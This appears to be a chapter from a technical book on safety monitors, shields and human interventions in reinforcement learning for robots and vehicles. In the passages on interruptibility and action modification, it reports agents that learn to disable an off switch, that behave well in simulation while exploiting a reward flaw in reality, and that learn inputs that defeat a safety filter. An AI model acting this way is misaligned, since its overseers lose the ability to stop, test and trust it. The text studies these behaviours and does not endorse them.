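A short list of models is a crude way to describe brakes that could have any strength within a range. Feng and colleagues instead prove safety for a whole family of models with unknown quantities. The shield uses the worst values still considered possible, and measurements narrow the range. In one of their train models, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the shield counts on braking of only

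θ_min · B − φ_max.

It uses this value in the braking inequality, so the train gains freedom as θ_min rises or φ_max falls.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The designers set a total safety budget, and every update spends part of it. Suppose the vehicle starts with a guaranteed braking of 1.2 m/s², and its deceleration readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². After 100 readings with an average of 1.4, an update that may be wrong with a probability of one in a thousand gives a new lower bound of

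1.4 − 3.09 × 0.3/√100 = 1.31 m/s².

The gap required for full acceleration falls from 2.04 to 1.89 m. At ten readings a second, collecting the data takes ten seconds of braking, or about seven stops from 2 m/s.

The agent can learn when to use the budget and which readings to combine, but it must decide without seeing their values. It also cannot reuse a reading in a later control cycle. Otherwise it could select readings that happened to be favourable, and the calculated probability would be wrong.

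An unknown quantity may also vary from place to place. For a train on a track of unknown slope, the specification limits how quickly the slope's effect can change with position, so a measurement at one point still bounds the effect nearby. If the vehicle's braking deceleration changed by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre, a value of exactly 1.4 m/s² at one point would guarantee at least 1.15 m/s² half a metre further on. The assumption would fail at the sharp edge of a puddle, where braking changes abruptly.

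In simulation, Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield. Both shields prevented all crashes. The table gives the average reward per episode after training and, for training without a shield, the number of crashes per run.

| Simulated task | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, no shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 111 |
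| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 5.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 987 |

Letting the shield learn recovered most of the reward lost to a fixed, pessimistic shield. The robot in the third task learned to seek information by approaching the river, switching on its lamp and following the bank until it found the bridge. Shielding added less than 15% to the training time.

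The guarantee covers only environments in the specified family. The bounds on a constant can tighten but never loosen, so if the vehicle's tyres wear down after the measurements, the shield will overestimate how well the vehicle can brake. The published algorithm checks each action against the current bounds but has no model monitor to detect when the environment no longer fits the family.

### A game against the disturbance

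*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system that learned such bounds, checked them during operation, and ran on a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter. The system represents everything its physical model leaves out as a disturbance d(x), an unknown function of the state x. For the quadrotor, d(x) is the difference between the actual vertical acceleration and the acceleration the model predicts.

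The safe set comes from a game between the controller, which chooses commands to keep the machine away from its limits, and an imaginary opponent, which chooses the worst disturbance within an assumed range. The value of the game, V(x), is the largest margin to the limits that the controller can guarantee for all future time from state x. The safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least zero. As in the Simplex architecture, the agent can choose any command while the state is inside this set. At the boundary, the safety controller takes over and uses the command that is best against the worst disturbance. If disturbances could weaken the vehicle's brakes by up to 0.6 m/s², its safe set would contain the states with a gap of at least v²/(2 × 1.4).

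A wide range for the disturbance leaves the agent little room, while a narrow one may be wrong. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the range with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits an unknown function to scattered, noisy measurements. For each state it gives a mean and a standard deviation σ, which is small near earlier measurements and large far from them. The range is

mean − zσ to mean + zσ,

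with z = 1.96 for a probability of 95%. If the mean disturbance at some height is 0.5 m/s² and σ is 0.1, the opponent may choose anything from 0.30 to 0.70 m/s². The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that the range is right along a whole flight can be lower.

Solving the game again with new data can take seconds or minutes, during which the quadrotor keeps flying with the old safe set. Meanwhile, an online validation step updates the Gaussian process and calculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the old range. Suppose new measurements move the mean from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s² while σ stays at 0.1. The probability that the disturbance lies between 0.30 and 0.70 drops from 95% to about 69%. If the threshold is 80%, the safety controller takes over, even though the quadrotor is still well inside its calculated safe set. A threshold closer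 to 95% would cause more interventions over minor deviations, while a lower one would increase the risk.

The contours of V surround the safest states. In theory, if the assumed range is right along just one contour between the present state and the limits, the safety controller can keep the machine from crossing that contour. Calculating the probability that the range is right along a contour requires considering many points at once, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25. The experiments therefore used the simpler check at the present state, which guarantees only that, with at least the calculated probability, the safety controller does not reduce V at that moment.

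### Flights with and without validation

Fisac and colleagues let the quadrotor learn only vertical flight, between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m, while a separate controller kept it stable sideways. A motion-capture system measured its position, and a laptop ran the learning and safety programs over a wireless link.

| Flight | Initial policy | Assumed disturbance | Online validation | New safe sets during flight |
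|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in mid-air | untrained | ±1.5 m/s² | off | no |
| Learning the range | tuned by hand | ±1.5 m/s², then learned | on | yes |
| Fan, with validation | tuned by hand | ±2 m/s² | on | no |
| Fan, without validation | tuned by hand | ±2 m/s² | off | no |

In the first flight, all the policy's weights were zero, so the quadrotor began by falling. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The agent initially failed whenever it regained control, and the safety controller kept intervening. After about 40 seconds the agent managed to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 m. The flight shows that the safe set can protect even an untrained agent, but it did not test the model monitor, which was switched off.

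The second flight shows why a learned range needs checking. After ten seconds of data, the system spent about two seconds calculating its first learned safe set, which was too permissive. Soon afterwards, the measured disturbances repeatedly came close to the edge of the assumed range. Validation triggered the safety controller several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the next safe set was smaller than the first learned set but larger than the original. The quadrotor resumed its path, and validation did not trigger the safety controller again.

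For the last two flights, the researchers placed a fan on the floor, aimed sideways and slightly upwards at a lighter quadrotor, and switched it on after about 45 seconds. The airflow made the sideways controllers work harder, which also disturbed vertical flight. Without validation, the quadrotor followed its path down into the airflow and hit the ground several times. With validation, the system detected the mismatch near the floor, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

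The difference between these two flights is the validation step, so the comparison tests a model monitor more directly than the simulations do. However, the paper does not report how many times the researchers repeated the flights, and it plots one trajectory for each condition. The flights show that online validation can prevent a real crash, but they don't provide a success rate. They also involve only two state variables, height and vertical speed. Gaussian processes and the calculation of the safe set both require much more computation as the number of variables grows.

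The fan was also an easier case than the wet floor. Its effect increased as the quadrotor descended, so the problem showed up in the measurements while there was still room to climb. Weak brakes can be detected only during braking. To keep the presentation simple, Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance does not depend on the command, although they note that the theory does not require this. The assumption would be dangerous for the vehicle, because measurements during acceleration would show no disturbance and the Gaussian process would treat them as evidence that the brakes work as expected.

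### Later work and its assumptions

Since these flights, researchers have proposed other ways to describe an uncertain model. Feng and colleagues argue that Gaussian process guarantees depend on assumptions about the unknown function that are almost impossible to check by experiment. Their method replaces these assumptions with explicit limits, such as how quickly a slope can change. Engineers can discuss and sometimes measure these limits, but someone still has to choose them correctly.

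*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) extends the proven controller monitor to agents that learn from images. Before the agent starts learning, the researchers train an object detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting each relevant object onto a background. The monitor uses the detected positions to check each action and replaces an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. The agent reached no unsafe state in any of four simulated environments. The safety proof assumes that the physical model is correct and that every detected position is within a fixed distance of the true one. Hunt and colleagues consider such assumptions reasonable for most practical systems. However, in the hallway experiment of Ivanov and colleagues, reflections made walls appear as open space, and a small position tolerance would not cover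 that error.

Fulton and Platzer, Hunt and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues ran their learning experiments only in simulation, so their results do not show how often real sensor noise would cause false alarms or hide a real mismatch. Real-DRL's mismatch check ran on a walking robot, but the hardware comparison removed the whole teacher rather than just this check, so it cannot show how much the check contributed.

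## How overrides change what the agent learns

An override can affect later trials because the agent learns from the resulting transition, even though it did not choose the action that caused it. Engineers therefore have to decide what to write into the replay buffer at each override. Their decision influences whether the agent learns to avoid dangerous actions, ignores the monitor or comes to rely on it.

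### What to write into the replay buffer

Suppose the vehicle is 1.20 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the agent proposes full acceleration. The braking inequality allows at most constant speed there, so the monitor substitutes full braking. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle is 1.01 m from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s. The reward for this step is −0.01, a small penalty for elapsed time, and the critic values the new state at 0.70. With γ = 0.99, the target is

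y = −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.68.

Engineers can credit this target to the executed action, the proposed action, both or neither. They can also subtract a penalty (here, 1) from the proposed action's target.

| Stored in the replay buffer | Target for full acceleration | Target for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action | none | 0.68 |
| Proposed action, no penalty | 0.68 | none |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.32 | none |
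| Both, with penalty on the proposed action | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| Nothing | none | none |

If the buffer stores the executed action, the critic correctly learns that braking at this point is worth 0.68. It gets no data on accelerating there, because the monitor always overrides that action. The critic's network instead generalises from states far from the wall, where accelerating is a good choice, and might estimate the value of accelerating here at 0.9. The agent then keeps proposing acceleration, and no data ever correct the estimate. The error also spreads to states further from the wall, because their targets use the value of this one.

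Storing the proposed action without a penalty teaches the critic that accelerating towards a wall 1.20 m away is as good as braking. This is correct as long as the monitor brakes. Without the monitor, one period of full acceleration would leave the vehicle 0.995 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s. Even if it then braked fully, it would hit the wall at about 0.66 m/s.

The penalty teaches the agent to stop proposing acceleration, but the engineers chose its size, 1, and the number has no physical meaning. If the penalty is too large, the critic may also undervalue gentler actions and neighbouring states, so the vehicle stops further from the wall than it needs to. A false alarm, for instance from a noisy distance reading, also penalises a safe action. Storing both actions lets the critic compare braking and accelerating directly, but it records two entries for one physical step, and one of them is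 invented.

Dropping an overridden step from the replay buffer forces the critic to extrapolate in the region where mistakes do the most damage. Dropping whole trials is worse. Suppose late braking leads to an override in eight trials out of ten and to a quick stop close to the wall in the other two. If engineers delete the eight, the buffer contains only trials in which late braking succeeded. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

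The experimental evidence favours a penalty. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested overrides on a pendulum and a quadrotor and found that training improved when each intervention reduced the reward. Replacing unsafe actions did best on average across five learning algorithms, ahead of shifting them to the closest safe action or offering the agent only safe actions. Offering only safe actions avoids the storage problem because the monitor never has to change what the agent proposes. Real-DRL and the forest robot keep the backup controller's actions in a separate replay buffer, so engineers can decide later how much weight to give them.

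### Which learning rules interruptions bias

A person standing by with a stop button is also a monitor with an override. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Those interrupted trips earn nothing, so the agent learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

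To define what should happen instead, they treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the machine follows

θ · I(s) · π_INT + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π.

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one that replaces it, such as full braking. I(s) is the probability of an interruption signal in state s, and θ is the probability that the system acts on the signal. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 while π still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. In other words, if the interruptions stopped at some late point, the agent would from then on perform almost as well as the best possible policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

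Whether an agent achieves this depends on how it calculates the critic's target. Q-learning, a classic off-policy algorithm, uses

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. The action that the machine actually takes next does not appear, so an override at that point leaves the target unchanged. Sarsa, a classic on-policy algorithm, uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′) with the action the machine really takes, including any override. If the critic rates gentle braking at 0.8 in the next state and an emergency stop at 0.5, and the operator triggers the emergency stop, Q-learning still counts 0.8 while Sarsa counts 0.5. Sarsa therefore marks down every route that leads to an interruption.

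Orseau and Armstrong prove that this bias can be permanent. In their example, with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total, or move to a second state for a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions that give no reward occur on at least half of its visits to the second state, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, and never learns that moving is better without interruptions. A small change, which they call Safe-Sarsa, removes the bias by computing the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the machine took.

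The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A monitor that always blocks acceleration near the wall violates the last condition, so θ, the probability that the system obeys a call for an interruption, has to stay below 1 during learning. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts decisions and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the system would still ignore about 10% of calls after an hour at ten decisions a second. A smaller constant reduces this share, but the vehicle must not ignore even a few calls to brake. The proofs therefore don't guarantee unbiased learning in the states where a safety monitor overrides every dangerous action.

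Most algorithms on real robots compute V(s′) from an action their current policy would choose, so their targets resemble Safe-Sarsa's. But they use neural networks on continuous states, which the proofs do not cover.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes feeding the agent simulated observations and rewards during an interruption, so that it appears to carry on undisturbed. On a physical machine, this would put simulated transitions in the replay buffer and bring back the sim-to-real gap.

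### How the stored action decides whether an override counts

Whether an agent learns to take overrides into account depends on the quantity its algorithm optimises. Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to off-policy and on-policy learning, but *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an on-policy variant of Sarsa can ignore overrides just as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep those that earn more, take every override into account because the selection depends only on total reward.

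Four algorithms were tested on small grids. In one grid, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and the on-policy variant left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and the on-policy variant ignored this effect and drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

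Whether an algorithm like Q-learning accounts for a change to the agent's action depends on which version of the action is stored in the replay buffer. If the buffer contains the action after the change, the critic learns what that action does, without accounting for the change. If it contains the original action, the critic learns the change as part of the physics. For the vehicle, engineers would want the critic to account for wear but not overrides, so the better choice is to store the command that the monitor sends to the motors. Storing the acceleration that worn motors actually deliver would exclude the effect of wear as well.

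In a third test, a supervisor ran the policy in a simulation before allowing it to act in reality, and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found a policy that did the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Engineers who test each new version of a policy in a simulator would face the same problem if the agent could distinguish the simulator from reality and the test result affected its reward.

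### Robots that learn from an operator's corrections

HIL-SERL, a 2025 system built on the SERL software, trains robot arms while an operator watches and takes over the controls when the robot gets stuck or heads for an unsafe state. The agent learns from the operator's actions, so in the terms used above, the system stores the executed action without a penalty. It writes the agent's own transitions to one replay buffer and the operator's corrections to both that buffer and a second one, which also holds earlier demonstrations.

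Storing corrections in both buffers gives them more weight in training. Suppose the first buffer holds 10,000 transitions, of which 1,000 are corrections, and the second holds copies of those corrections and 1,000 transitions from demonstrations. If half of each training batch comes from each buffer, corrections make up 30% of the training data instead of 10%. This helps because successful transitions are rare early in training, but it also amplifies the operator's mistakes.

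Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, examined 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging up a decorative knot. People acted consistently when picking up the knot, but inconsistently in the steps that needed precision. The researchers' method, SiLRI, therefore limits how far the policy may depart from the average human action in each state:

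|policy's action − average human action| ≤ κ · σ(s).

The constant κ sets how strict the limit is, and σ(s) is the spread of human actions in state s. If operators of the vehicle braked with a spread of 0.1 m/s² at 1.4 m from the wall and 0.6 m/s² close to it, a κ of 1 would hold the policy near the human average at 1.4 m and let it rely more on the critic close to the wall. On real robots, SiLRI reached 90% success 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. However, a small spread does not guarantee that the human actions are good. If operators consistently braked too early, the spread would be small and the method would hold the policy to their habit.

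*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an alternative called RLIF, which gives the agent a negative reward when each intervention starts. This amounts to penalising the agent's action, and it requires the operator only to judge that something was going wrong, not to supply a good correction.

### Training with fewer human interventions

An operator gets tired and can watch only a limited number of robots. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on a single recorded demonstration. Its system, AutoSERL, compares the position of the robot's hand with a section of the recording that moves forward over time. If the hand is more than 2 cm away and the nearest recorded point lies ahead, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm. If the robot makes almost no progress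 for 20 steps while in contact with an object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, AutoSERL permanently disables them so that they do not limit further learning. The researchers tested the final policies without interventions. Policies for inserting a USB stick, inserting a plug and hanging up three different objects each succeeded in all 50 test episodes. With plain SERL and the same training time, the best of the five policies succeeded in 20 of 50. The robots always started from the same arrangement in this comparison, and a person still had to label each episode as a success or failure.

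Lin and colleagues let a second learning agent decide what controls the robot. It has three options: the policy, a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, and a program that combines ready-made movements. Choosing the controller or the program reduces the second agent's reward. At first, both work so much better than the policy that the second agent might never give the policy a chance to improve. The system therefore reserves probe windows, in which only the policy may act. A probe succeeds if the robot makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The windows get longer after several successes in a row and shorter after a safety failure. A person can still take over at any time.

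They compared four systems on a robot arm with five tasks, including inserting tubes, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel:

| System | Average success | Average human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene, with help learned in advance | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The last column measures the operator's workload. It doesn't measure how independent the policy is, because a robot that relied on the two automatic helpers for every movement would still have a human intervention rate of zero. To judge the policy, engineers need the share of time in which anything other than the policy was in control.

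### Intervention rate as a measure of progress

In *HiFun*, Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026) count a trial as a success even if the operator rescues it, so they also track the intervention rate, which is the number of steps under human control divided by all steps in an episode. If the operator controls the vehicle for 12 of the 40 steps in a trial, the rate is 30%, whether or not the vehicle stops in the right place.

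Their robots use multi-fingered hands for tasks such as driving a screw with a power drill and dispensing liquid with a pipette. HiFun first learns the finger movements and freezes them as a skill. A second policy then learns how to move the arm and when to use the skill. The operator can guide the arm and trigger the skill with a button instead of controlling every finger. The training gives each correction a weight that depends on

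Q(s, human action) − Q(s, policy's action),

so the policy imitates a correction more closely if the critic rates it above what the policy would have done. On two tasks, the full method succeeded in every trial. Giving all corrections equal weight reduced success to 60%, and leaving out the imitation reduced it to 40%. This weighting depends on the critic, though, so a critic that overrates a dangerous action will also play down the correction that prevents it.

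Within an hour of training, HiFun's intervention rate fell towards zero on all six tasks, and the final policies succeeded in 98.3% of trials on average. A version of HIL-SERL with the same button for corrections still needed frequent help after an hour, and its final policies averaged 13.7%. HIL-SERL's success rate was 83.7% in the study by Lin and colleagues, which shows how much such figures depend on the task and the hardware.

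### Removing the monitor after training

Some developers, such as Liu and colleagues, switch interventions off once a policy can manage without them. They reason that a demonstration is rarely the best way to do a task, so constant guidance would limit what the policy can learn. A safety monitor can also reduce performance through delays and false alarms. Mao and colleagues switched off the teacher after 20 episodes in one test, and the results suggest that a learner can become safe by itself.

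Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield that corrects actions must stay on after training, whether the agent learns from its proposed actions or the corrected ones. If it learns from proposed actions without a penalty, its best policy may well include unsafe proposals, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. A penalty discourages such proposals but may not eliminate them. Storing only executed actions may not eliminate them either, because the critic has no data on the actions the shield blocked.

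The case for keeping the safety monitor is stronger if the agent keeps learning, because the agent continues to explore and its next update may bring back an unsafe action that it had stopped proposing. If the policy is safe, the monitor will rarely intervene, so keeping it has little downside. By contrast, designers can remove guidance that only speeds up learning once the policy performs well without it.

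The number of interventions can fall because the monitor has become more permissive, even if the policy is no safer. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. If engineers raise the vehicle's assumed braking from 1.5 to 2 m/s² during training, the gap required for full acceleration at 2 m/s falls from 1.68 to 1.31 m. A policy that accelerates until the vehicle is 1.5 m from the wall would trigger an override under the old setting, but the same policy would not under the new one. A human operator can also become more permissive because of tiredness or growing trust in the robot.

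Engineers can separate the two explanations by applying one fixed monitor to the logs of every version of the policy. Suppose the number of trials with at least one override fell from 40 to 10 per 100 after the change in assumed braking. If the old monitor, applied to the proposed actions in the new log, would have intervened in 38 trials, almost all of the decline comes from the change in the monitor. If it would have intervened in 12, the policy has improved. The comparison should count trials rather than steps because the old monitor's first intervention would have changed the rest of the trial.

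A fixed monitor can still have gaps, and an agent may learn to use them. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. Engineers therefore need trials without overrides, in which they measure the outcome itself. For the vehicle, they could subtract 1 m from the agent's distance reading. The agent would then try to stop before an imaginary wall without help, while the usual monitor stayed active for the real one. If the agent stopped in time in all of 50 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The result would apply only to the version of the policy they tested.

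## Monitors that judge the learning itself

A vehicle that never leaves its starting point passes every check described so far, because it stays clear of the wall, its motion fits the physical model and its policy needs no overrides. But it has not learned its task. Each trial on a real machine takes time and causes wear, so engineers also need to know whether learning is succeeding and how long it will take.

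Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho specify three properties for this purpose. Quality of learning concerns whether the agent has gathered enough data to judge its policy. Distance to the optimal policy compares that policy with the best one. Time to learn is the predicted number of steps the agent will need to evaluate a new policy. The monitors for all three read the same trace and do not interfere with learning. They assume a finite number of states and actions because they count how often the agent has tried each action in each state.

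### A patrol car with 54 cases to learn

The paper's example is a fictional police department that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station every hour from midnight to six. The state is the hour and the car's location, which gives 6 × 3 = 18 states. The action is the area to patrol next, so there are 54 state-action pairs. The reward runs from 0 for no crime spotted to 3 for a very severe one. A patrol can take longer than planned, so the car sometimes misses a shift, and nobody knows in advance how often this happens or where the crimes will be.

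One night produces a trace of six steps, one for each hour. Each hour has nine pairs of location and action, and the agent sees only one of them per night. If it explores at random and all nine are equally likely, the first night always shows a new pair, but once eight pairs have occurred, the last one takes another nine nights on average. Covering a single hour takes

9 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) ≈ 25 nights

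on average. Covering all six hours takes about 40 nights if the hours are independent. By then the agent may have seen some pairs only once, which says little about how often a patrol runs late or how much crime it finds.

### Quality of learning

An obvious test of learning is whether the value function has stopped changing. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho reject it because chance can make the values look settled too early. Their monitor instead estimates how wrong the values could be, given the amount of data. It needs access to the policy and a trace in which each entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It then goes through these steps:

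1. From the stored transitions, estimate the average reward of each state-action pair and the probability of each next state. If the agent has sent the car from the docks to the slums at one o'clock 20 times and it arrived on time 15 times, the estimated probability is 0.75.
2. Use these estimates to calculate the value of every state under the current policy.
3. Estimate the bias and the standard deviation of each calculated value.
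4. Divide both by the value itself and compare the results with two thresholds. The property holds if every state is below both.

The formulas for step 3 come from Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and R the vector of expected rewards. The values are

V = X R, with X = (I − γP)⁻¹,

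where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of X is the expected number of visits to one state after starting from another, with later visits discounted. If only the rewards were uncertain, the errors would cancel out on average. But P enters through a matrix inverse, so errors in the transition probabilities can also shift the average, and this shift is the bias. The approximations are

bias ≈ γ² X Q V + γ X B and covariance ≈ X W Xᵀ.

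Q describes the errors in the transition probabilities, and B describes how they coincide with errors in the rewards. W has one entry per state. If the policy always takes the same action in that state, the entry is the variance of r + γV(s′) divided by the number of observations. Multiplying by X passes each state's error on to the states that lead to it. With N observations, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√N, so with enough data the standard deviation is larger than the bias.

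Mannor and colleagues tested the formulas on 164 million records from a mail-order company deciding which customers to send a catalogue. They divided the data into 250 samples and treated the value calculated from all the data as the true value. With γ = 0.98, the true value lay within two predicted standard deviations for 95.5% of the samples, almost exactly the expected share. With γ = 0.996, this fell to 92.2%, because the approximation gets worse as γ approaches 1. Each sample had about 10,000 observations per state, which a patrol car visiting each state every third night would need 82 years to collect.

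For the patrol, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho's formula requires a relative bias below 0.05 and a relative standard deviation below 0.02, but their text swaps the two limits. The formula fits their plot better. The plot's axis for the standard deviation ends at about 4%, so the policy would have met a 5% limit from the start, yet the plot marks a later moment when the property becomes true. The formula also lacks an absolute value, so as printed it would accept a bias of −30%. An implementation should limit the absolute value of the bias.

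The monitor's verdict is "unverified" until every state-action pair has occurred at least once, because the formulas need data on each pair. The verdict is then usually "violated" until the estimates are good enough, and finally "satisfied". For a rough idea of how long this can take, suppose the hourly reward has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the agent explores at random and γ is 0.5. Each state is then worth 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, and after N visits to every state, the estimated value has a standard deviation of about 1.05/√N. To bring this below 2% of the true value, or 0.06, the agent needs about 310 visits to each state. If it visits each state once every three nights, that takes about 930 nights, or two and a half years.

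The published plots, which show the length of the trace on a logarithmic scale, are consistent with this estimate. One of them enlarges the range from 8 to 10 "around convergence". The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but if it is natural, the range runs from about 3,000 to 22,000 steps, or 500 to 3,700 nights. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho report that when the property became true, the actual error of the values was smaller than the estimated bias. The verdict was correct in that run, but a real police department would have waited more than a year for it.

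The monitor calculates the values itself, without using the agent's critic. A "satisfied" verdict means that the data are sufficient for evaluating the policy. A programming error in how the agent calculates its targets could still make its critic wrong, and this monitor would not detect that.

### Distance to the optimal policy

Even a policy whose value is known precisely can be poor. For rewards that are never negative, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho measure its quality with the optimality ratio

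η(s) = value of the current policy in s / value of the optimal policy in s.

Since nobody knows the optimal policy, the monitor has to estimate it from the trace. If it used the same data to choose the policy and to evaluate it, it would tend to overestimate the policy's value. Suppose two actions both have random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent has tried each 25 times. The higher of the two sample means will, on average, be about 0.11 too high. When Mannor and colleagues used 1% of the mail-order records both to choose a policy and to evaluate it, they overestimated its value by about 6% of the optimal value.

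The remedy is to split the trace. In the patrol example, the monitor takes a random 5% of the transitions as a calibration set and calculates the best policy for them. It then uses the other 95% to estimate that policy's value, bias and standard deviation σ. For both policies it computes the interval

value − bias ± 2σ,

which should contain the true value with a probability of about 95%. The lower bound on η divides the lowest plausible value of the current policy by the highest plausible value of the optimal one. The upper bound divides the highest by the lowest and is at most 1.

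Suppose that in some state the current policy has an estimated value of 3.0 with σ = 0.05, the calibrated policy has 4.0 with σ = 0.06, and the bias is negligible. The intervals are 2.9 to 3.1 and 3.88 to 4.12, so η is between 70% and 80%. The patrol property requires a lower bound of at least 50% and an upper bound of at least 70% in every state. This state meets both conditions, so the policy is not too bad there and could be close to optimal. With little data, the intervals are wide and the upper bound is often 1, which meets the 70% threshold however good or bad the policy is. The property therefore also requires that the values of both policies meet the bias and standard deviation limits from the quality check.

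The probability that both intervals are correct is at least 90%, not 95%, and the probability that they are correct in all 18 states at once can be lower still. A larger problem is that the calibrated policy may be far from optimal. After 1,000 nights, 5% of the trace is 300 steps, or fewer than six for each state-action pair. If the current policy is worth 4, the calibrated one 5 and the true optimum 8, the monitor estimates a ratio of 80% when the real one is 50%. Splitting the data does not help, because it only ensures a fair evaluation of the calibrated policy. Mannor and colleagues point out this problem and doubt that a general solution exists.

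The ratio also depends on how engineers write the reward. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But with γ = 0.5 it adds 2 to both values, so a ratio of 3/4 becomes 5/6. With γ = 0.99 it adds 100, and the ratio becomes 103/104, or about 99%. For the vehicle at the wall, which receives a small penalty at each step, engineers would have to add such a constant to use the ratio. The difference between the two values would be a safer measure.

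*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) bounds how much worse the agent's policy is than the best possible one, without relying on a calibrated policy. Before each episode, the algorithm calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each state and action by adding or subtracting a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. The agent takes the action with the highest optimistic value. In the starting state, the best possible policy is worth at most the optimistic value, and the agent's policy is worth at least the pessimistic one. If these values are 9.0 and 7.5, the agent's policy is at most 1.5 worse than the best. With a probability chosen in advance, the bounds hold in every episode.

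*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) recommends using a policy only once its certificate is below a chosen tolerance. A monitor can check this rule and give a clear verdict. But the certificates come from an algorithm that deliberately tries actions it knows little about, which is dangerous when a robot is near a wall. They also need a lot of data. Dann and colleagues tested them in a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions. When they changed the distribution of situations after 2 million episodes, the certificates rose along with the true distance to the optimum, and the correlation between the two was 0.94. The whole test took 4 million episodes, which would take a robot more than seven years at one episode a minute.

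### Time to learn

When crimes move to other places or the agent changes its policy, the old values no longer apply. The third monitor predicts how many steps the agent needs to learn new ones. It assumes that the policy stays fixed in the meantime, that the agent learns on-policy with a constant learning rate α, and that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. At each update, the agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way to the target.

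If the agent updates all its estimates at once, each round changes them by at most

γ̂ = 1 − α(1 − γ)

times as much as the round before. Let Δ̄ be the largest possible first change and ε the tolerance. The changes fall below ε after at most

M_u = log(Δ̄/ε) / log(1/γ̂)

rounds, rounded up. A real agent updates only the pair it has just visited. The monitor therefore multiplies M_u by the average number of steps between visits to the rarest pair, which is 1 divided by p(s)π(s, a), the long-run share of steps in which that pair occurs. If the resulting number M_t is within the permitted limit, the property holds.

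In the example, the police want to re-evaluate a fixed schedule of two hours in the slums, one at the station and three at the docks. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, the decay factor is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The values can range from 0 to 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, so the largest first change is 6. With a tolerance of 0.05,

M_u = log(6/0.05) / log(1/0.625) ≈ 10.2.

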